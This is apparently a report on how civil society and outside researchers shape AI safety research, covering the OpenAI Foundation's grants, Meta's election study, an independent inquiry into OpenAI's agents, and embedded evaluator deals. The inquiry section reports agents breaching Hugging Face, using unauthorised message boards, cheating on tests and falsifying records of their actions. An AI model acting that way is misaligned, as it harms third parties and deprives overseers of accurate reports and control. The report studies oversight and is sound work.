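OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing its plans. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation kept control of the business and a 26% stake in it, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the two boards shared all but one member.

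Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, presents the Foundation's stake in OpenAI as an advantage, since the Foundation can give away more as the company grows. But the stake also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid funding research that would hurt the company, which a funder with no shares in OpenAI would not have. If a study of harm from ChatGPT took 1% off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper. That is more than the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 to give away over the next year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). A single study would rarely do so much damage, and there is no evidence that this concern has decided a grant.

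The Foundation can also decide how much to give. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, but this one is exempt because it is legally a public charity. Paying out 5% would mean giving about $6.5 billion a year, which might be difficult because its wealth is mostly shares rather than cash.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a community grant-maker, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's charity and company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". She prefers the model California used in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became businesses and their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards. Such a foundation can fund research that embarrasses an insurer without its directors' approval. But it has no power over how the insurer treats patients, whereas the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI.

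The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the company. It could presumably press OpenAI to study a neglected harm, which would be more valuable than most grants. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who founded the technical safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had joined its board and this committee. He comes closest to being a civil society member with real authority over a laboratory's safety work. But he joined as an individual expert and had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. No outside organisation voted him in, and his seat did not come with a grant.

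### Ten experiments in public input

OpenAI's nonprofit first paid outsiders to work on participation in May 2023, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how the public could decide what rules an AI system should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested the questions, such as how far ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes, and chose the ten winners. Most winners were academics and technologists, but they also included Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines. OpenAI had said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding.

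In January 2024 OpenAI announced a small team, called Collective Alignment, to build on the experiments. In August 2025 the company published a survey of about 1,000 people in many countries. It compared their views with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. This gave the public a little influence over the models' behaviour, two years after the grants and through a survey run by OpenAI. The survey concerned a model's values, as did the exercise that produced Anthropic's principle on disability, and none of the ten teams gained a say over what OpenAI studied.

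### What the nonprofit commission asked for

OpenAI consulted representative organisations much more seriously in 2025. That spring it announced a commission to advise on its charitable work, gave it 90 days to report, and said the board would "consider" what it heard (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) pointed out that the timing suited the company. OpenAI had to finish its restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment, so it needed to show that its nonprofit still mattered.

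The commission's work appears to have been more than a formality. Its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, one of the foundations created by the insurers' conversions. Over three months, the commission heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, including unions, faith bodies and civil rights groups. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) says it initiated every meeting and could speak freely to OpenAI's most senior researchers.

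Many of the people the commission met complained that consultation comes after the important decisions. The commission therefore wanted communities to help set funding priorities, and to see how their advice had changed a decision or why it had not. It also wanted the nonprofit to hire people from those communities and to fund independent safety research.

In its reply, the board thanked the commission and promised to keep listening. It did not commit OpenAI to any of the ten recommendations, but OpenAI later acted on some of them.

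| Proposal | Position by early November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fast grants to community organisations | The People-First AI Fund committed $50 million in 2025 and $50 million in 2026 |
| Continued control by the nonprofit | In place, though OpenAI had announced this in May 2025, before the report |
| A board whose highest loyalty is to the public mission | The charity and the company had nearly the same directors in January 2026 |
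| Regional hubs that help design funding priorities | Apparently none; local grant-makers can apply for money to pass on, within topics the Foundation chose |
| A public record of how advice changed decisions | The Foundation says feedback changed its 2026 topics, but not what the feedback was |
| Independent safety research | Promised under the AI Resilience programme |
| "Red-teaming hubs" where civil society tests AI systems | Apparently none |
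| An independent report card after a year | None among the Foundation's announcements from June to early November 2026 |

The Foundation gave money much more readily than it shared decisions. The first $50 million was about 0.04% of the value of its stake. The commission disbanded after reporting, so it could not press for the rest.

Much of its report is too abstract to check, and a board could claim to have become a "civic operating platform" without changing very much. The report suggested research on young people's mental health and what it called algorithmic isolation, but it did not turn the concerns of 500 people into a ranked list of questions. With such a list, produced by a method like the James Lind Alliance's, the Foundation would at least have had to explain why it was funding something else.

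### Grants to orchestras and food banks

For its first round, the People-First AI Fund invited proposals on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity from nonprofits with budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. Nearly 3,000 applied in the month to 8 October 2025. The form had four short questions, which helped groups that had never written a research bid. In December the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of the applicants, an average of about $195,000.

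OpenAI chose the themes. OpenAI says that Daniel Zingale, the commission's convener, and his team then reviewed the applications with outside specialists and some commission members, and that the Foundation's board made the final decisions.

Their role may have created conflicts of interest. The recipients include the Dolores Huerta Foundation, which Huerta founded, and at least four organisations whose leaders or statements are quoted in the commission's report: PICO California, Radio Bilingüe, Hispanas Organized for Political Equality, and an association of African American school superintendents. The overlap may be innocent, since groups that had met the commission were more likely to hear about the fund, and OpenAI openly favoured its home state. But the announcement does not specify which members reviewed applications or whether they stood aside when they knew an applicant, information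 the Foundation could easily publish.

Most recipients do not work on technology. They include a food bank, several dance companies, a suicide prevention coalition and the National Institute for Workers' Rights. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) describes a Pittsburgh youth orchestra organisation that received $90,000. The organisation proposed to explore an app that would match a conductor's comments to the relevant moments in a rehearsal recording, which sounds useful but is not safety research.

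The grants were unrestricted, however, so recipients could spend the money as they liked, which is more freedom than most research grants allow. If the helpline charity in the earlier example had won one, it could have paid a researcher to study emotional dependence on chatbots without asking OpenAI to approve the question. But it would have gained no say over OpenAI's own research and no access to the company's data.

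The board chose the recipients of the remaining $9.5 million without an open call. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), most of the money went to health projects, such as Dollar For, which helps poor patients get their hospital bills forgiven.

The second round moved further from research. The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) names three topics: community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. It excludes research centres and think tanks housed within larger institutions. Applicants must also have public charity tax status, which American unions lack, although a union's charitable arm can apply. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced grants to 163 nonprofits and said they could use any company's AI tools or none.

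### Money for safety research

The Foundation funds safety work through a separate programme, AI Resilience, led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. At the start of June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, more than both rounds of the People-First AI Fund combined. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and understanding AI's effects on young people.

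The Foundation chose these areas itself. Zaremba describes no open call and no role for community organisations in choosing them, although the commission had asked for open calls and shared priorities less than a year earlier. He also proposes independent institutions to evaluate models, and this proposal would suit a technical safety nonprofit such as METR. The area on young people includes AI's effect on human connection, so the helpline charity's question fits this programme better than it fits the British institute's Alignment Project.

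He did not name the recipients or say who had selected them. The Foundation promised to do so "soon", but in early November none of its ten most recent announcements was about these grants, so it is too early to judge whether any recipient gained a say over safety research. A grant to run an evaluation might let a nonprofit choose its own tests or might specify them in detail, and the size of the programme does not show which.

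Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the Foundation still had no executive director and that its board and programme heads, several of whom came from the company, were in charge. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) adds that Anna Makanju, who heads the Foundation's work with civil society, was previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact.

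The company also gives research grants directly, including its contribution to the Alignment Project in Britain. In December 2025 it offered $2 million, mostly to nonprofits, for studies of AI and mental health. At the time it faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions. Critics called the programme "grantwashing" and argued that small grants give researchers a conflict of interest without addressing the largest risks. The concern about conflicts of interest is hard to dismiss, because a study that found serious harm could become evidence against the company that paid for it. Failing to address the largest risks is a limitation of almost any small grant, and $2 million could still pay for several useful studies.

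### Whether a grantee can criticise its funder

PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, provides the best evidence on this question. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that formed to oppose the company's restructuring plans, and also won $450,000 from the People-First AI Fund. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for American charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more. According to Vox, several other early grantees also belong to the coalition.

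So OpenAI did not exclude its critics, but asking for more grants is a safe criticism for a grantee to make. A harder test would be whether OpenAI gave another grant to a recipient that had said publicly that ChatGPT had harmed its members. OpenAI planned to pay the first round by the end of 2025, and once an organisation has received an unrestricted grant, the funder can do little about what it says. A researcher who is paid in stages and needs OpenAI's permission to test its models has more reason to be careful, because OpenAI could withhold later payments or access.

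Some critics who were not grantees fared much worse in 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its restructuring, and OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised it. Particle News counts at least seven, six of which were not involved in the lawsuit. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Midas Project and Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws. OpenAI sought information about the groups' funding and any contact with Musk.

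Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Encode received a subpoena from OpenAI in early August and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally received another. *OpenAI #15*, by the critical newsletter writer thezvi, reprints Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy arriving as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin says OpenAI also demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies that Encode had helped to draft. He called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidation and denied that Encode had ever spoken to Musk or taken his money.

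OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected this. According to The Decoder, he told critics that Encode had involved itself in the case by siding with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its opponents. He added that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of the request. Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit, and a company may legitimately ask whether its opponent in court is paying for a campaign against it. It is much harder to see why a dispute over OpenAI's structure required a campaigner's messages about a transparency law, or why groups outside the case should hand over so much about their donors. Responding to a subpoena also costs money, even for a group with nothing to hide. Some of the nonprofits reported legal delays, and some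 said insurers had refused to cover them. Ross, who had served on OpenAI's commission months before, called the subpoenas "distressing".

There is no evidence that OpenAI linked the subpoenas to its grants. A small charity considering an application could still see that OpenAI had paid some of its critics and subpoenaed the records of others.

### Pooled money from outside the laboratories

A charity that does not want OpenAI's money has other options. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a joint commitment of $500 million over five years. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages part of the money in a pooled fund, and each foundation grants the rest itself. The commitment averages about $100 million a year, a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation promised for a single year.

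Some of this money also comes from technology. Pierre Omidyar made his fortune from eBay, and large foundations usually own shares in many companies. Mozilla has long earned most of its revenue from a search deal with Google, so it has more to lose from research that damages Google. But none of the ten controls OpenAI or depends on it for most of their wealth, so they can fund research that damages OpenAI without putting that wealth at risk.

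Pooling money does not create this independence by itself. The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 and has more than $10 million, combines money from philanthropists with contributions from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A grantee depends less on any one company, but may still hesitate to study a problem that all four companies would prefer to avoid.

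Humanity AI's founders chose five areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and the economy, and security. The union that wanted research on workplace surveillance would find a better fit in this list than in a laboratory's, but it would still be applying under headings written by foundations, with no vote on which questions came first. A fund can therefore be independent of the laboratories without giving civil society organisations a say in its priorities. The foundations could change this at fairly low cost by reserving part of the fund for questions ranked by unions, patient groups and other representative organisations, and no company could veto the result.

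They cannot buy access to a laboratory's unreleased models, usage logs or internal test results. Suppose the helpline charity used a Humanity AI grant to survey 2,000 randomly chosen teenagers and found that 20 were emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 1.5%, and 20 cases are too few to show which kinds of conversation make the problem worse. The charity could ask volunteers to share their chat histories, but the worst-affected teenagers might be the least willing. OpenAI could look for signs of such dependence in millions of conversations, and it decides which outsiders may do so.

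## Outside researchers working with company data: Meta's election study and the 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's agents

A few technology companies have let outsiders work with internal records that no survey could replace. Meta did so for a study of the 2020 US presidential election, and OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In both cases the outsiders reached their own conclusions, but the company decided which records they could use and ruled out some questions.

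### How Meta and the academics shared the work

In early 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to study with outside academics how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Joshua Tucker of New York University and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas led the outside group. Munger's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* puts the group's size at 17, while Velasco Rivera's *On-Platform Experimental Research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 Election* (2023) counts more than two dozen. No civil society organisation appears to have helped choose the research questions.

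Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project from June 2020. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, read its emails and drafts, and conducted 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about how the project worked.

The academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together. When they disagreed about methods, the academics decided. An academic was the lead author of every paper, and the academics controlled the interpretation of the results. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and hired their own publicists.

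Meta's staff handled the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to use such data directly, but the outside researchers on the election study refused to do so. They checked the code instead, and could watch on a shared screen as Meta's staff ran an analysis.

The teams also registered their hypotheses and methods before they saw any results, which makes it hard to switch to a more flattering measure later or drop a study that turns out badly. Another rule kept the findings from Meta's managers until a few weeks before publication. Neither safeguard helps if the company keeps a question out of the research plan.

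Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features. They could compare Facebook's usual feed with one that showed posts in chronological order, but they could not design a different feed and test whether it made people less hostile to the other party. Meta may, understandably, not have wanted academics creating work for its engineers. But this meant the academics could only study whether existing options did harm, and testing a better design might have been more useful to the public.

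### Independence by permission

Writing in the journal Science in 2023, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not want other companies and academics to copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". Meta's own account, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), claims that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Both descriptions are partly true. Nobody at Meta told the academics what to conclude, but they depended on the company for all their evidence.

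The outside academics also depended on knowing what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One group of academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. A helpline charity would find this harder than the academics, several of whom had studied social media for years, because it would know even less about what data a company stores.

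Meta's staff also influenced the order of the work. Of the 17 planned papers, they recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first. They had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes him on how a cynic might read this: the first widely publicised results would suggest that Facebook needed little new regulation. He also saw an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order and probably would have chosen it anyway. But a company that can tell which studies are unlikely to harm it has an advantage in any discussion about what to do first.

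The academics had no control over how Meta described the results. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause" harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that hardly anyone claims social media is the only cause. Science objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Tech Policy Press' *The politics of social media research* reports that the academics also disagreed with it. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers, but Tucker and Stroud persuaded it to wait.

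The first four papers appeared in July 2023, more than three years after the project began. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published more results from it in May 2025, after Americans had voted in another presidential election.

### Emergency changes to the feed

A later dispute concerned changes Facebook made that the academics did not control. In the feed experiment, people given a chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the usual algorithm-ranked feed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in Science that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation in November 2020, while the experiment was running. They estimated that the measures cut the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds by about a quarter.

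Suppose, for example, that 4% of posts in both feeds normally come from untrustworthy sources, and that emergency measures cut the share to 3% in the algorithmic feed but leave it at 4% in the chronological feed. Researchers comparing the two feeds would conclude that the algorithm protects people from misinformation, although only the emergency version does.

The researchers defended their findings as accurate for the period they had studied, and accepted that the results might have been different in another period. Facebook had announced some of the measures at the time. Science let the paper stand and published an editorial about the importance of context. This seems fair, because the measurements were sound, but readers who thought they described Facebook's normal algorithm had good reason to feel misled.

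Munger concludes from the project that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies, so governments should make companies measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce more information, but the companies would still be doing the measuring. An outside team could at least demand a dated log of every change to the product during a study, which would take a company little effort and would have prevented much of this argument.

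### Who set the questions at OpenAI

The inquiry into OpenAI's agents took four weeks, whereas the Meta project took years to plan and publish. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's findings and the terms under which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, so the whole team came from technical safety nonprofits.

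On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. A day later, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions in the proposal, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, even though a company has an interest in blaming a test rather than its models. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the test's tasks had no solution of the kind the instructions required, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

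The agreement left out three of METR's original topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. In a presentation at a security conference, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

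The public therefore got a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but no independent view of whether OpenAI should have prevented it or had since fixed the problem. The inquiry may have been kept narrow partly for speed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. This justifies postponing the other questions, but OpenAI did not commit to a second inquiry to answer them.

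### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, along with about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

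The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. The extra days mattered because the first records were badly incomplete. OpenAI began with about 80 transcripts and soon added about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and put the coverage at roughly 30%.

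For the third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and coverage rose to a little over 90%. With the fuller set, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, which a report based on the original two days would have missed. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but they had no right to return, and a company with more to hide could have stopped supplying transcripts when coverage was at 30%.

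Three people also could not read millions of words of transcript in six days, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that these agents made errors, sometimes accepted a transcript's account of events without question, and could conceivably have lied to them. The team checked what it could by hand. Using another company's model would have removed one source of doubt, if OpenAI had been willing to let a competitor's product process its transcripts.

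### Who reviewed the report

OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published word for word. It also withheld some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model, saying these were its intellectual property.

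The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is useful because readers learn how much the cuts matter without learning what was cut, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement.

OpenAI commented on drafts three times between 2 and 20 August. It made redactions, and its feedback led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Wijk and colleagues did not get to read OpenAI's own report before both reports came out on 26 August. They admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they changed a finding to please OpenAI. But even honest investigators will feel the same pressure if they need a company's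 goodwill for their next investigation.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the compulsory powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board's staff can publish a harsh report on one plane crash without worrying about losing access to the next.

Wagner had listed several conditions for independent research with a technology company. Four of them allow a comparison of the two projects.

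| Condition | Meta's election study | Inquiry at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company is not the only source of money | No: Meta paid the costs, though the academics took no pay | Largely met: no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Researchers can use the raw data | No | Yes, for the records OpenAI supplied |
| Researchers can learn from insiders | Yes, if they knew what to ask | Yes, from nine researchers |
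| Researchers can guide the order of the work | Partly: Meta's staff influenced it | Yes, within the agreed questions and dates |

OpenAI's terms were better on all of these except perhaps the third. But the academics working with Meta had more control over the text, because Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds, while OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

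An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory, has access to its systems and staff, and can start work without waiting for an incident. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring such evaluators into his company. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies joined four others in a voluntary White House accord that included independent outside audits. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

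Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture therefore does not meet a condition that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

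Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in mid-October six METR researchers received company laptops, desks, and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block them, but it can require cuts in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

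METR is the only evaluator at this level. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, organisations on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Because Anthropic assigns the tiers, it controls which organisations can publish unfavourable findings without its approval.

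In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews, regardless of the contract terms.

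On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will study.

| Assessor | Subject | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to come out |
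| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | This one run, with a wider study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

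Under Apollo's interview terms, if an engineer says that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The terms protect OpenAI from rumours and stop it from burying a claim completely, but they are weakest when nobody wrote anything down, which is when staff testimony matters most.

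Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and chooses which staff they meet. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but most of the terms it cites come from the announcements. thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step but concluded that they fell well short of employee-level access. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

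### Whether evaluators can choose their own questions

METR seems to have wide freedom at Anthropic, since press accounts of the agreement mention no fixed list of questions, but it is too early to know how METR will use it. The two reviews of Anthropic that METR published on 20 October and 5 November both assess sections of a risk report that Anthropic had written. Someone reviewing a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but the company has already chosen what to argue about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier risk report, says that Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence it did not publish.

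At OpenAI, METR can decide what to search for, which experiments to try and what to pursue next within the chosen training run. That is more discretion over research than a union or charity has had in any laboratory's safety work. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it agreed to less. If METR suspects that a problem began in another run, it cannot investigate that run.

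The evaluators announced so far are technical safety nonprofits and companies, and none is a representative organisation. Anthropic is in early talks with other candidates, including Hugging Face, also a company. The evaluators have the skills to test whether a model deceives its developers, but if they also decide which risks deserve attention, they are likely to look for the risks they already study.

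Managing access takes substantial resources. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. Few patient groups could run a confidentiality system like this, and a laboratory would be right to worry if one tried with only two staff.

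### What the terms leave unstudied

Even METR's team at Anthropic cannot access customer data. This sensibly protects users, but it also excludes the conversations that the helpline charity would need to study emotional dependence. The union that wants research on workplace surveillance would face the same restriction, because the employers who use Claude to monitor staff are Anthropic's customers. The most generous access agreement in the industry is therefore much better suited to studying how a model behaves in training and testing than to studying what people do with it.

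Meta's study may be a better model for the charity. It recruited consenting users, surveyed them several times and linked their answers to their activity on the platform. A laboratory could do the same with adults who volunteer, and with teenagers if they and their parents consent. The charity could help write the survey and decide what counts as dependence, while the laboratory's staff handled the conversations. Volunteers might differ from other users, and the charity would have to rely on the company's analysis, as the academics did. But it could ask for code checks, a registered plan and control over the text, all of which Meta accepted.

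An embedded evaluator could also take questions from organisations that have no access themselves. For example, a union could ask whether a model reports workers to their managers without being told to, and METR could test this within its agreement with Anthropic and publish the answer. The published terms neither forbid nor provide for this, so it would depend on whether METR wanted to spend its time that way.

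All of these arrangements need the company's consent, which it can refuse or withdraw. If a company is sued, courts can force it to produce documents it would never show an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. But the state's lawyers choose what to ask for, and they are looking for breaches of the law.

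European law goes further for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a regulator for data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Nonprofit organisations that do scientific research can qualify as well as universities. Applicants write the research question, and the regulator decides whether the request meets the law's conditions. The platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but cannot reject a project because it dislikes the subject. The law was written for platforms and gives nobody a comparable right to an AI laboratory's training records.

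## How the cases compare, and where each constraint applies

The eight cases contain eleven arrangements, because some hosts treated different outsiders differently. The table shows the strongest role, from none to leading, that outsiders had at each of the five stages of research. A dash means the work did not reach that stage.

| Arrangement | Outsiders with the strongest role | Naming topics | Ranking them | Designing a study | Carrying it out | Publishing |
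| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU research projects | Civil society partners | Advise | None | Lead | Lead | Share |
| Medical priority-setting partnerships | Patients, carers and charities | Share | Share | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |
| Columbia Convening | Mozilla and other nonprofits | Lead | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore Consensus | Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute | Share | – | – | – | – |
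| US consortium | Member organisations | Advise | Unclear | Advise | Unclear | None without clearance |
| British institute's grants | Technical nonprofits | Suggest, within a set remit | Advise | Lead, with a grant | Lead, with a grant | Not stated |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Scholars and clergy | Consulted | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's commission and grants | Community groups | Advise | Advise | Lead, in their own projects | Lead, in their own projects | Lead, in their own projects |
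| Meta's election study | Academics | Share | Share | Lead | Share | Lead |
| Inquiry into OpenAI's agents | METR, Redwood Research | Share | Lead, within agreed questions | Lead | Lead | Share |
| METR's access to Anthropic | METR | Lead | Lead, for its own work | Lead | Lead | Share |

These are the best outcomes in each case. Many partners in EU projects had much weaker roles. The last row relies on early press accounts.

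Representative organisations have a strong role in choosing topics only in medicine. In the AI cases, they advise, or they lead their own projects without access to company data. The outsiders who work with company records are technical nonprofits and, at Meta, academics. They mostly design and carry out studies after the company has limited the questions.

Outsiders have the least power at the ranking stage. The Columbia and Singapore agendas hardly rank their topics at all. METR can rank only its own work. It can spend a month studying deception instead of sabotage, but it cannot reassign Anthropic's researchers. None of the eleven arrangements gives an outside organisation a vote on how a laboratory uses its staff and computers. Even in medicine, where patients vote on a list of priorities, funders may ignore the list.

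Outsiders seem to gain power when the institution they want to influence needs something from them. AIDS activists could discourage patients from joining trials, and METR can make a company's safety claims more credible than its own staff can. A union or a helpline charity has less that an AI company needs. This is conjecture, but it would explain why good arguments for including them have had so little effect on AI companies.

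### Why companies seldom involve the public

In *Going public*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2023) asked people in the AI industry what stops them from involving the public. The study used 12 interviews, held in 2022 and perhaps early 2023. Nine were with practitioners at commercial AI laboratories who were interested in public participation, ran such projects or would have to act on the results. The other three were with experts on participation from universities and civil society.

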